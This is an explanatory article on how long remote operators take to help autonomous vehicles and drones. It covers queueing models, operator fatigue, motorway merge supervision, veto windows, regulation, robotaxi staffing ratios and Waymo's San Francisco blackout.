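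Software could estimate how urgently each vehicle needs help. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to read a short message from each vehicle describing the road, nearby objects and the planned path. The model writes an explanation for the operator and scores urgency from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger. The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the camera images, and the model takes an average of 4.4 seconds to respond.

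A score counted as a failure if it was below the human-verified score or more than two points above it. FleetAgent failed on 12.1% of test cases, and the general-purpose models tested failed on about 14% to 16%.

These figures are less impressive than they look. About 85% of the test cases used paths that human drivers had actually taken, most of which were presumably safe. If the correct score was 2 or less for all of those paths and higher for all the altered ones, a program that always answered 2 would fail on only about 15% of cases, yet be useless for ranking. The test also used recorded scenes, with no operators and no queue. Because the messages list only what the vehicle has detected, the model cannot warn about a pedestrian the vehicle has missed.

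Even good advice about which vehicle to help next may help less than calculations predict. In the robot search experiments by Lewis and colleagues, people did worse than expected when software directed them to a particular robot. For now, the evidence better supports ranking obvious emergencies above routine requests than putting the whole queue in an exact order.

### Where the queueing formula fails

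The formula assumes an endless supply of vehicles, but a vehicle that is already waiting cannot request help again. Suppose ten vehicles each run for an average of ten minutes before needing help, which takes an average of one minute, and both times are exponentially distributed. The operator is then busy 79% of the time. An exact calculation gives a mean wait of 104 seconds, while the formula gives 220 seconds for the same utilisation. The formula therefore overestimates the wait for small fleets, and is more accurate for a large fleet whose vehicles seldom need help.

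The formula also treats service time as fixed by the problem, when it depends on the person too.

#### Operators who slow down

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, let service time depend on how busy the operator has recently been. They describe this with a number x, which rises towards 1 while the operator works and falls towards 0 while they rest:

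**rate of change of x = (b − x) ÷ τ**

Here b is 1 during work and 0 during rest, and τ sets how quickly the effect of past work fades. In an earlier experiment, the researchers found a U-shaped relationship between x and service time, which was longest when x was very low or very high.

They prove that the best way to keep the queue from growing is to hold back new tasks whenever x is above a certain threshold, even if vehicles are waiting. As an invented example, suppose τ is five minutes and a job takes 60 seconds when x is 0.7 or lower, rising steadily to 120 seconds when x reaches 1. An operator who never rests eventually serves 30 vehicles an hour, while one who pauses for about 22 seconds after each job, until x falls back to 0.7, serves about 44.

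The proof applies to identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals and can all wait, but delaying help to a vehicle in danger would be a mistake. The proof does not show that real operators slow down this steeply. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) notes that the model also simplifies by setting the service time when a task starts, so it cannot represent an operator tiring halfway through a long one.

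Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, reach a similar schedule for a different goal. To get the most from a fixed amount of time, their operator works without rest until reaching a maximum utilisation, then alternates between work and rest. They assume this maximum in advance, so their result does not help establish what it should be.

#### Operators who hurry

People can also respond to a long queue by spending less time on each vehicle. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) models an operator who examines drone footage for anything unusual. The operator gathers noisy evidence over time, so a longer look makes a correct answer more likely. In the simplest version of the model, someone who is right 84% of the time after 30 seconds is right 92% after one minute and 98% after two.

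Reducing the time per job from 60 to 30 seconds in the 70% example would cut the mean wait from 140 seconds to 16, but raise the share of wrong answers from 8% to 16%. Some wrong answers would also return the vehicle to the queue. Srivastava and colleagues propose software that recommends a time for each task, based on the value of a correct answer and the penalty for making other tasks wait. If that penalty is high enough, the recommended time is zero for every task.

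*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) similarly lets the operator choose how thoroughly to do each task, or skip it to shorten the queue. Skipping may be acceptable when the tasks are surveillance pictures, but an operator still needs to respond to a stranded passenger.

### Merging onto a motorway

Some requests for help lose all value if an operator can't respond immediately. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) consider driverless cars that join a motorway while a remote operator takes control of any dangerous merge. If every operator is busy, the car merges unsupervised.

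A car needs an operator if it and a vehicle on the motorway could both reach the merge point within a set time t. The greatest distance a vehicle can cover in that time is:

**distance = speed × t + ½ × maximum acceleration × t²**

Hickert and colleagues use 5 to 8 seconds for t, which is how long people needed to take control safely in at least one earlier setting. A vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second, with a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, can cover about 138 metres in 5 seconds and 232 metres in 8. The system therefore has to call slower operators while the vehicles are further apart, which gives those operators more merges to supervise.

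The assumption is optimistic for someone who has just opened a video link, because viewers in the Delft experiment were still getting better at placing cars after 9 seconds. But vehicles rarely accelerate as hard as they can, so operators would usually have more time than t before the car reached the merge point.

#### How many operators it takes

With k operators and no waiting, the share of dangerous merges that go unsupervised is:

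**(aᵏ ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᵏ ÷ k!)**

Here a is the average number of merges that need an operator at any moment, and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. The formula assumes that merges arrive at random.

The researchers estimate that one operator could supervise every motorway merge for 18 cars if each 18-minute trip includes a single one-minute merge and the merges arrive with no gaps or delays. If merges arrive at random with the same average load (a = 1), a single operator would miss half of them. Covering 99.9% of merges would take six operators for 18 cars, or 21 operators for 180 cars. The larger team is much more efficient, but it still covers fewer than nine cars per operator.

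#### Why cooperation reduces demand

Connected cars reduce uncertainty about where they will go by sharing their planned paths. A merging car then only has to avoid the place where a connected car will be, instead of every place that car could reach. Cooperating cars also change speed to leave a gap for the merging car, which holds back the human drivers behind them.

In the simplest calculation, a human-driven car has a 10% chance of being able to reach the merge point in time. Five cooperating cars on the same stretch lower this chance to 7.8%, a 22% reduction. If human drivers tend to bunch up behind the cooperating cars, the reduction is about 44% with five cooperating cars and 68% with fifteen. When 30% of vehicles are autonomous, one team covers 99.9999% of dangerous merges with cooperation and just over 90% without it.

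These calculations assume an idealised single-lane ring road with freely flowing traffic. They do not determine how much the cars that make room would slow other vehicles.

#### A simulated day in California

Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, examined this by using traffic counts to reconstruct all motorway traffic in three counties, with 1,097 merge points, on Wednesday 1 August 2018. They set t at 5 seconds. The table shows the largest number of operators needed at any moment, with the daily average in brackets.

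| County | 25% autonomous, unconnected | 25% autonomous, cooperating | 75% autonomous, unconnected | 75% autonomous, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 24 (7.2) | 24 (5.8) | 59 (21.5) | 37 (10.8) |
| San Bernardino | 22 (5.7) | 20 (4.9) | 49 (17.0) | 30 (7.7) |
| Los Angeles | 32 (8.1) | 25 (7.0) | 67 (24.2) | 38 (12.0) |

Cooperation reduced the number of operators needed, with larger reductions as autonomous cars became more common, and lowered average traffic speed by at most about 3%. But in two of the nine combinations of county and traffic mix, cars that only shared their plans needed fewer operators than cars that also made room.

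The researchers report that remote supervision needs over 99% fewer operators than having one person for every car. However, their operators supervise only merges, while a person in the car would also deal with roadworks, lane changes and everything else. A fairer comparison is with operators who supervise every merge. Against that baseline, calling operators only for dangerous merges and having cars cooperate reduced peak demand for operators by 34% to 73%.

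With 25% unconnected autonomous cars, a team large enough that no car has to wait, even at the peak, would be busy only 25% to 30% of the time. It would probably need even more people, because the simulation allows no breaks or gaps between tasks, and another day could have a higher peak.

Combining the counties' teams reduces the number of operators needed, and the reduction grows as the required reliability rises. Three separate teams with an average of seven dangerous merges each would need 42 operators in total to cover 99% of merges, or 31 if they worked together. To cover 99.9999%, they would need 69 separately and 46 together.

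The choice of 5 seconds affects all these results. Hickert and colleagues justify it with the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which over 80% of average takeover times were below 5 seconds, and with figures from the robotaxi company Cruise, whose staff answered 98% of remote sessions within 3 seconds. Neither figure shows how long an operator needs to understand the traffic. If operators need closer to 10 seconds, more merges will need supervision and each will occupy an operator for longer.

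### More operators, faster service or fewer requests

For vehicles that can wait, the queueing formulas allow a direct comparison of possible improvements. The table's baseline is one operator who is busy 70% of the time, with a mean service time of 60 seconds and a CV of 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Change | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 140 s |
| A second operator shares the work | 35% each | 8 s |
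| Every job takes 20% less time | 56% | 61 s |
| 20% fewer requests of every kind | 56% | 76 s |
| 20% fewer requests, all of them easy (20 s each, leaving a CV of 0.9) | 65% | 120 s |
| Less varied service times (CV of 0.5) | 70% | 88 s |

Adding a second operator shortens the wait most but doubles the wage bill. The second operator helps much less if they know little about the vehicles, and does not reduce the time each vehicle needs once its turn comes.

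Faster service and fewer requests have the same effect on total delay. When every job is 20% shorter, a vehicle waits 61 seconds and then needs 48 seconds of help, a total of 109. With 20% fewer requests, each remaining request delays its vehicle by 136 seconds, but one in five of the original problems causes no delay, so the average across the original problems is again 109. Preventing a request also removes the chance that the operator misses it or answers it wrongly.

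Developers will probably automate the easy requests first, and these take the operator the least time. If the 20% of requests that disappear took only 20 seconds each, the remaining jobs average 70 seconds and the mean wait falls by 20 seconds. It would fall by 64 seconds if requests of every kind became 20% rarer. A company that counted requests would report 20% fewer, but the average time a stranded vehicle spends waiting and being helped would fall only from 200 seconds to 190.

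## Adding the delays and comparing them with the time available

An operator can help a vehicle in time only if the total response latency is shorter than the time available, which runs from when the problem starts until it is too late to correct it. Adding up the delays gives an average latency, but some vehicles wait far longer.

In an invented example, a vehicle raises an alert that an operator with nothing else to do would notice in 2 seconds. Service takes 60 seconds on average, with 10 spent understanding the situation and 50 deciding and sending a command. Alerts arrive at random, service times are exponentially distributed, and other vehicles keep the operator busy half the time.

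| Part of the latency | Busy 50% of the time | Busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | 2 s | 2 s |
| Distraction (queue wait) | 60 s | 140 s |
| Situation awareness | 10 s | 10 s |
| Command | 50 s | 50 s |
| **Mean total** | **122 s** | **202 s** |

### When the parts can be added

The latency equation always holds for a single incident that someone has timed, because distraction time is whatever remains after subtracting the other three parts from the total. Its prediction can be wrong when an engineer measures the parts separately and adds them, because the parts may overlap, or a busy operator may take longer over one of them than the engineer measured.

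The mean total delay is the sum of the mean delays for each part, even when the parts are correlated. Correlation does affect how often the total is long. Suppose an operator has recently looked at half the vehicles. For those, noticing an incident takes 1 second and understanding it takes 4. For the rest, noticing takes 3 seconds and understanding takes 16. The means are 2 and 10 seconds, so the mean total is 12 seconds. But half the incidents take 19 seconds, because slow noticing always coincides with slow understanding. If the two delays were independent, only a quarter would take that long.

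The means also have to describe the same kind of incident. Praetorius, in *An Integrative Model of Drivers’ Take-over Time in Semi-Automated Driving*, pooled published experiments to estimate when drivers reach each stage of a takeover. On average, drivers put their other task aside for the last time 3.84 seconds after the alert, but took control after 2.56 seconds. The model defines putting the task aside as the earlier stage, so these averages are out of order, presumably because different experiments measured different stages.

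### Why percentiles do not add

With random arrivals and exponential service times, waiting plus service also has an exponential distribution. For a mean service time S and utilisation ρ:

**share of vehicles taking longer than t = e^(−t × (1 − ρ) ÷ S)**

At 50% utilisation the mean is 120 seconds, but one vehicle in twenty takes more than 360. At 70%, one in twenty takes more than about 600 seconds.

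Adding the percentiles of the wait and the service time gives the wrong percentile for the total delay. At half load, one case in twenty has a service time above 180 seconds, and one in twenty has a wait above 276 seconds. These sum to 456 seconds, but the true 95th percentile of the total is 360, because the vehicles that wait longest seldom have the hardest problems. Adding medians gives too low a figure. Half the vehicles do not wait, so the median wait is zero and the sum is just the median service time of 42 seconds, while the true median of the total is 83 seconds.

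Drivers' takeover times have a long tail too. In Praetorius's simulation, the mean takeover time was 2.56 seconds, but 7.86% of drivers had not taken control 5 seconds after the alert, and 1.37% still had not after 8 seconds. Some of the experiments gave drivers longer warnings, so these shares may be too high for people who know they have only a few seconds.

### How the parts affect each other

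The total of 122 seconds is slightly too high because a busy operator can notice an alert while still helping another vehicle. The 2 seconds of noticing then pass during the wait, so they add to the delay only when the operator is free. This lowers the mean to about 121 seconds.

A much larger error arises when a vehicle does not detect its own problem. Suppose an operator who does nothing but scan the fleet would find the problem in 45 seconds on average. Adding the usual 60 seconds of waiting and 60 of service gives an estimated latency of 165 seconds. But operators stop scanning while they help other vehicles. If they always answer alerts first, they have to clear those already waiting, and any that arrive in the meantime, before they start to scan. At half load this takes 120 seconds on average. New alerts then interrupt the scan, so it takes 90 seconds on average instead of 45. The operator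 therefore finds the problem after an average of 210 seconds and sends the command after 270.

At 70% utilisation, the sum gives an estimate of 245 seconds, but the actual mean is 677 seconds. Both calculations assume that the operator resumes each scan where it stopped and that undetected problems are too rare to add to the workload. A company that measured distraction time only for vehicles with alerts would therefore badly underestimate it for those without.

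Prior awareness shortens both noticing and understanding, so testing a new display on understanding alone could miss the time it saves in noticing. A long wait in the queue can cancel the benefit of prior awareness, since the vehicle's surroundings change in the meantime.

### A collision, a blocked robotaxi and a lost drone

The next table compares the same operator with invented deadlines. A command is late if it comes after the time available.

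| Situation | Time available | Late at 50% utilisation | Late at 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with an obstacle 60 m ahead | 2.5 s | Almost all | Almost all |
| Robotaxi blocking an ambulance due in a minute | 60 s | 62% | 75% |
| Robotaxi stopped in a side street | 600 s | 0.7% | 5% |
| Drone drifting towards a building | 40 s | 73% | 83% |
| Drone able to hover on its remaining battery | 420 s | 3% | 12% |

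**An imminent collision.** The car has to start braking before it reaches the obstacle, so:

**time available = distance ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)**

At 15 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, this is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 seconds. In 122 seconds the car would travel 1,830 metres. Even with no queue, it would travel 180 metres while the operator noticed the alert and understood the scene. The operator therefore cannot be relied on to prevent a collision, and the car has to brake by itself. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles are consistent with this. Under these rules, as quoted by the French transport directorate (DGITM, 2024), a remote intervention operator "shall not drive" the vehicle, and the automated system continues the driving task.

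**A blocked robotaxi.** Once the car has stopped, the deadline depends on what it is blocking. The software may report the same fault for both robotaxi cases in the table, so an operator who sees only the fault code cannot tell which vehicle to help first.

**A drone that loses its navigation.** Without satellite positioning, a drone can estimate its movement from its accelerometers, but a constant error b in the measured acceleration makes the position error grow with the square of time:

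**position error = ½ × b × time²**

If b is 0.05 metres per second squared, the error reaches 40 metres in 40 seconds and 372 metres in 122 seconds. The operator has much longer to respond if the drone can hold its position with a camera. For example, if the battery will last ten minutes and the flight home takes three, the operator has seven minutes.

### What buys time

A safe fallback, such as stopping or loitering, allows the most time for a command to arrive. For 99% of commands to arrive in time, a vehicle must be able to wait about 555 seconds at 50% utilisation, or 923 seconds at 70%. A vehicle parked off the road can easily wait that long, but one stopped in a live lane may not be able to. A Canadian proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, gives the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as possible stopping places. Experts drafting guidance on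 the UN's new rules have put off the question of what happens when the chosen place contributes to a collision.

Early requests also help, unless they create too much extra work. If a vehicle can wait 300 seconds, 8% of commands are late at 50% utilisation. Asking for help 60 seconds earlier cuts this to 5%. But if unnecessary early requests raise utilisation to 60%, about 9% of commands are late.

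Slower driving adds only seconds to the time available. Halving the car's speed to 7.5 metres per second raises the time available before the obstacle from 2.5 to 7.25 seconds. The extra time helps the car's software and perhaps someone already watching the road, but not an operator who takes two minutes to answer.

Limits on where vehicles operate can remove the shortest deadlines, for example by keeping robotaxis away from railway crossings. But keeping the drifting drone four times as far from buildings only doubles the time available, to 80 seconds, because its error grows at an increasing rate.

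### Transition times in the rules

Under UN Regulation 157, drivers have 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request from an automated lane-keeping system before the car can begin to stop. The system keeps driving during that time. According to the text that MarkLines reproduces, it must switch off films and other non-driving activities on the car's own displays as soon as it makes the request. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) lists an amendment, in force since January 2023, that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. At that speed a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds.

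Most drivers can take the wheel within ten seconds, but viewers in the Delft experiment needed nearly that long just to work out where the other cars were. The ten-second rule is an even poorer guide for remote operators, because it assumes one driver per car and no queue.

A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One version, UN Regulation 185, should enter into force in January 2027, according to an official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. It relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, documented safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer will presumably have to show that its vehicles allow enough time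 for an operator to respond, rather than rely on one figure for every situation.

In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed tighter rules for handing control to a person in the vehicle. The vehicle would move to a safe stop if too little time remained for a handover, or if the time ran out before the person was suitably engaged. The summaries on GlobalAutoRegs refer to the "time available" for the transition but give no fixed number of seconds. The group also proposed that an advance notice should not count as the start of the handover, so vehicles could warn people early without starting the handover period.

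The rules for remote operators are less developed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a complaint that Regulation 185 mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which disables the automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposed clarification that the automated system keeps performing the entire driving task while it receives remote help with tactical decisions. In October 2026, the United Kingdom suggested that new requirements might cover what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not arrive. The lack of such requirements is the most important gap for operator delay, because when requests for support arrive at random, some vehicles will always wait longer than planned.

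China's national standard, described in SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), requires a fallback in cars that drive themselves but may call on a person to take over. If the person fails to take over, the system must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk, and it must be able to change lanes to do so, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and a year later for all types.

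### When silence counts as consent

A veto window, as used in management by exception, has the opposite default. If the operator does not notice the alert, or is busy with another vehicle, the action goes ahead as if they had approved it.

With a 30-second window, the operator in the worked case would respond too late to 79% of announcements at 50% utilisation and 87% at 70%. Even with no other vehicles to help, they would be late for 63%. The log would show "no veto" in every case, so an investigator could not tell from it whether the operator had agreed, was still thinking or had never seen the message. The window would have to last about six minutes for 95% of responses to arrive in time at 50% utilisation.

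Requiring approval avoids these silent errors but makes every vehicle wait for the operator. Suppose 2% of proposed actions are wrong and the operator always recognises them. With the 30-second window, about 1.6% of all proposals are wrong and still go ahead. If approval is required, no wrong actions go ahead, but each vehicle waits 122 seconds on average instead of 30. Requiring approval is therefore better if one wrong action does more harm than about 97 minutes of vehicle waiting time. A wrong turn into a side street probably does less harm than that, while driving onto a railway line probably does far more.

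Designers can set different defaults for different actions. If the operator does not respond, the vehicle could go ahead with an action it can easily reverse but stop before anything dangerous. Starting the countdown only when the operator opens the message would keep silence from counting as consent if the operator never saw the message, but not if they opened it and were interrupted.

Regulation 185 is itself going through a veto window. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying agreement that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. Agence France-Presse counts 62 parties, so blocking it would take 13 objections. A government that never reads the notice has the same effect as one that agrees, but six months is ample time to read and respond.

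### Showing the operator the cost of delay

An instruction that is safe when the operator sends it can be dangerous by the time it arrives. For example, "Turn now" may be right for the gap on the operator's screen, but the gap may have closed by the time the car moves. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by showing how the risk of a collision changes with the delay.

In their system, a car that is unsure asks the operator a short question, such as whether a gap is large enough for a turn. The delay τ runs from the question to the execution of the answer, so it includes both the human response and transmission in both directions. The software predicts the movement of the nearest other vehicle and estimates:

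**safety of an action = probability that the two vehicles do not overlap at time t + τ**

An action counts as safe if this probability exceeds 1 − λ, where λ is the accepted risk. The system overlays the result on an overhead view, where the safe areas shrink or shift as τ grows. Before the car carries out an answer, its own planner checks that the action is still possible and rejects outdated commands.

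Xie and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with one other vehicle. Software played the operator and made the car brake if the estimated collision risk was above 0.3. The baseline operator judged the current scene as if the answer would take effect immediately. The table gives collision rates without and with the correction for delay.

| Delay | Merging | Turning right | Turning left |
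|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 100% → 16% | 80.8% → 9% | 49% → 12% |
| 0.3 s | 100% → 37% | 82.8% → 34% | 46% → 16.3% |
| 0.4 s | 100% → 66% | 97.3% → 72.8% | 53.8% → 37.1% |

The paper's table lists the first two baseline figures for left turns in reverse order, but its text and reported reductions fit only the order given here. The number of trials is also unclear, because the researchers report 100 trials per configuration, which could not produce a rate of 80.8%.

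The largest improvement, a ninefold reduction for right turns, came with the shortest delay, 0.2 seconds. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, almost three-quarters of right turns ended in a collision despite the correction. No person looked at the map, so the experiment supports including delay in the risk calculation but does not show that the display helps people decide. The delays were also too short for a human response and closer to the delay of a video link. The worked case's delay of 122 seconds is about 300 times the longest delay tested.

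Better predictions could improve the results at 0.4 seconds but could not extend the method to two minutes. If the software's estimate of another car's speed is off by 1 metre per second, the predicted position will be off by 0.4 metres after 0.4 seconds and by 122 metres after 122 seconds. By then, the car has probably left the junction and others have taken its place.

A slow operator can still help by giving an instruction that does not depend on the exact moment, such as "turn left when there is a gap of at least six seconds". The car then times the turn with its own sensors. This works when the car can measure gaps but cannot determine whether the turn is allowed. If it cannot detect the oncoming traffic reliably, it should stay where it is or take another route, because the operator's answer will be too out of date to make the turn safe.

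## Operator delay in robotaxi fleets, drone fleets and swarms

Robotaxi companies mostly ask their remote operators for instructions that do not need precise timing. The car sends a question and acts on the answer only when its sensors show that it can, so a delay of several seconds is usually tolerable and one operator can serve dozens of cars. The companies publish little about how long their cars wait for answers. The most detailed public record of a fleet whose requests exceeded what its operators could handle comes from a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

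### Advice, remote driving and monitoring

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) distinguish remote assistance from remote driving in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or permission, for example by identifying an object or approving a manoeuvre, and the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes. Shi and colleagues treat monitoring, which means observing the data a vehicle sends, as preceding or accompanying the other two, because an observer does not influence the vehicle's movement.

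In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote operators. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only advise, and that if a lorry gets no answer, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also said their operators do not drive the vehicles.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets an operator prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. The company said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

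Waymo's operators wait in a pool, and software assigns each request to someone certified for that type of question. They do not watch the cars, so detection depends mainly on the cars themselves, and nobody scans the fleet for problems that the cars miss. Zoox says that its staff monitor the fleet but step in only when a car requests help.

### What the published response times cover

Of the seven letters, only Waymo's gives a time that includes the human response. Waymo reports that "a matter of seconds" passes on average between a car's request and the delivery of advice, including transmission in both directions and the operator's time to review and answer the request. The other figures in the letters cover only the network link.

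*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, reports on the investigation and adds figures from follow-up questions. The table combines the two sources.

| Company | One-way network delay | Where the operators work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Nevada |
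| Nuro | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Markey's office considers these differences a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has established a limit for remote assistance. The difference between 150 and 250 milliseconds hardly matters when a car is waiting at a blocked junction.

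Waymo reports an average delay but no worst case. It says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an operator answers, and the longer a request waits, the more chance the car has to resolve it alone. If the average covers only the requests that operators answer, it leaves out many of the slow ones. It also counts only from when the car requests help, so it excludes any time the car took to recognise that it needed help.

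A quick answer can also be wrong. According to Markey's report, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. The report raises the possibility that a slow connection had shown the operator an outdated picture. That seems unlikely if the delay was typical, because a school bus normally keeps its sign out for much longer than a quarter of a second. The case weakens the companies' assurance that their software will reject unsafe advice. A car may be able to detect a cyclist in its path, but if it requests help to determine whether a bus is loading children, it may have no better information with which to overrule the operator.

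The companies also try to limit operators' fatigue and distraction, but their rules differ widely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and keeps phones out of reach. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor and lets staff leave the pool whenever they are tired. None of the companies reports in its letter whether these measures shorten response times or prevent mistakes.

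### How many cars each operator serves

As of February 2026, Waymo has about 70 operators on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control*. That is about 43 cars per operator, but some of the cars are parked or charging. The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If cars on the road average 15 mph, about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment, or about 23 per operator.

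By September 2026 the fleet had grown to over 3,800 cars, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. That would be about 54 cars for each of the 70 operators on duty in February, though Waymo may have added staff since. The article also states that Waymo employs only 70 remote operators, but that is the number on duty at any one time. Keeping 70 operators on duty day and night takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week.

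The ratio alone is not enough to work out how often Waymo's cars request help, because the calculation also depends on how long each answer takes and how busy the operators are. A commentator quoted by the website Human Progress nevertheless takes the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting help. The next table uses assumed handling times and utilisation to give the average distance between requests that would fit Waymo's mileage and staffing.

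| Operator time per request | Operators busy 25% of the time | Operators busy 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3.8 miles | 1.9 miles |
| 30 s | 11 miles | 5.7 miles |
| 120 s | 45 miles | 23 miles |

The distances would be shorter if the table also counted requests that cars resolve themselves. Waymo says its operators' interactions typically last seconds, which suggests that the upper rows apply to its fleet, so its staffing is compatible with a request every few miles.

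That would be close to the last known rate for a large American fleet. Cruise's cars in San Francisco triggered one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average, according to a 2023 figure that Hickert and colleagues cite. Cruise has since left the robotaxi business, and its rate is a poor guide to today's software. Waymo reports that its requests per mile have fallen materially, but withholds the numbers as a trade secret. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their operators intervene.

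Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This drop does not establish how much less help the cars need. If other requests had stayed equally common per mile, total requests per mile would have fallen by almost 90%, but the obstacle share would also fall if other requests had become more common.

The commentator quoted by Human Progress also says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, and have since relaxed the rule. This source is weak and gives no request rates or response times for Baidu or any other Chinese company. The staffing requirement also does not show how many cars an operator could have handled.

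### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an operator to confirm that they can proceed. That evening the requests piled up, and cars waited at junctions.

At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative withheld the number of stopped cars, citing trade secrets, and acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) released the number and a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

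| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, for a total of at least 53 hours. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the rest. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move.

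The 1,593 stops include cars held up by congestion and other drivers, so they do not show how many cars sought confirmation. Under the commission's definition, a stop counts only if the car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo argues that nobody can be sure of this without reviewing each case. The filing does not give the number of confirmation requests or the response times.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its first account of the evening, states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is a count of successful crossings, and Waymo says the cars asked for confirmation only occasionally. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because many of the stops may have had nothing to do with a dark signal.

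#### Where the delay came from

The number of crossings is surprisingly small for the backlog it supposedly caused. If cars had asked for confirmation at each of 7,000 crossings, and an operator had taken 20 seconds to answer each request, the total would have been 39 hours of work. Seventy operators with nothing else to do could have finished it in 33 minutes, and they would barely have noticed it if the requests had been spread over the afternoon.

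So the day's total cannot be the whole explanation. Many requests probably came at once, since Waymo describes a concentrated spike. Operators also had the rest of the fleet to serve, and perhaps only some were certified for this kind of request. Cars may have sent more than one request at the same junction, and each answer may have taken longer than usual because the streets were chaotic. Waymo has not published enough information to separate these causes.

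Network problems may also have contributed to the delay. People in the industry suspected that the power cut had disrupted mobile phone service and kept the cars from reaching their operators. A Waymo spokesperson seemed to confirm this two days later, according to Gaslamp's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. The company's account in the January filing attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests and does not mention the network. If cars could not reach their operators, hiring more operators would not have helped those cars.

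Waymo emphasises in its letter to Markey that its cars keep making their own decisions while they wait for advice, but the evening showed an exception. At dark signals, according to the filing, a car that has asked for confirmation waits until an operator deals with the request, so any delay in the answer holds up the car and the traffic behind it. Hundreds of cars stopping this way can clog a district, even though stopping is a safe fallback for a single uncertain car.

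#### Noticing a problem with the whole fleet

Each car could promptly report its own uncertainty, but the company was slow to recognise what the reports had in common. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said Waymo had responded well after the city told it about the problems but needed to be more proactive. An operator answering one confirmation after another sees a series of dark junctions, so somebody has to look at the whole queue to recognise a power cut.

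Waymo says that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. It says staff can also now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their need for confirmation. Marking a region is the more powerful change, because one decision about a district can replace hundreds of nearly identical decisions about junctions. However, a wrongly marked region could affect every car inside it, whereas wrongly approving one crossing endangers one car.

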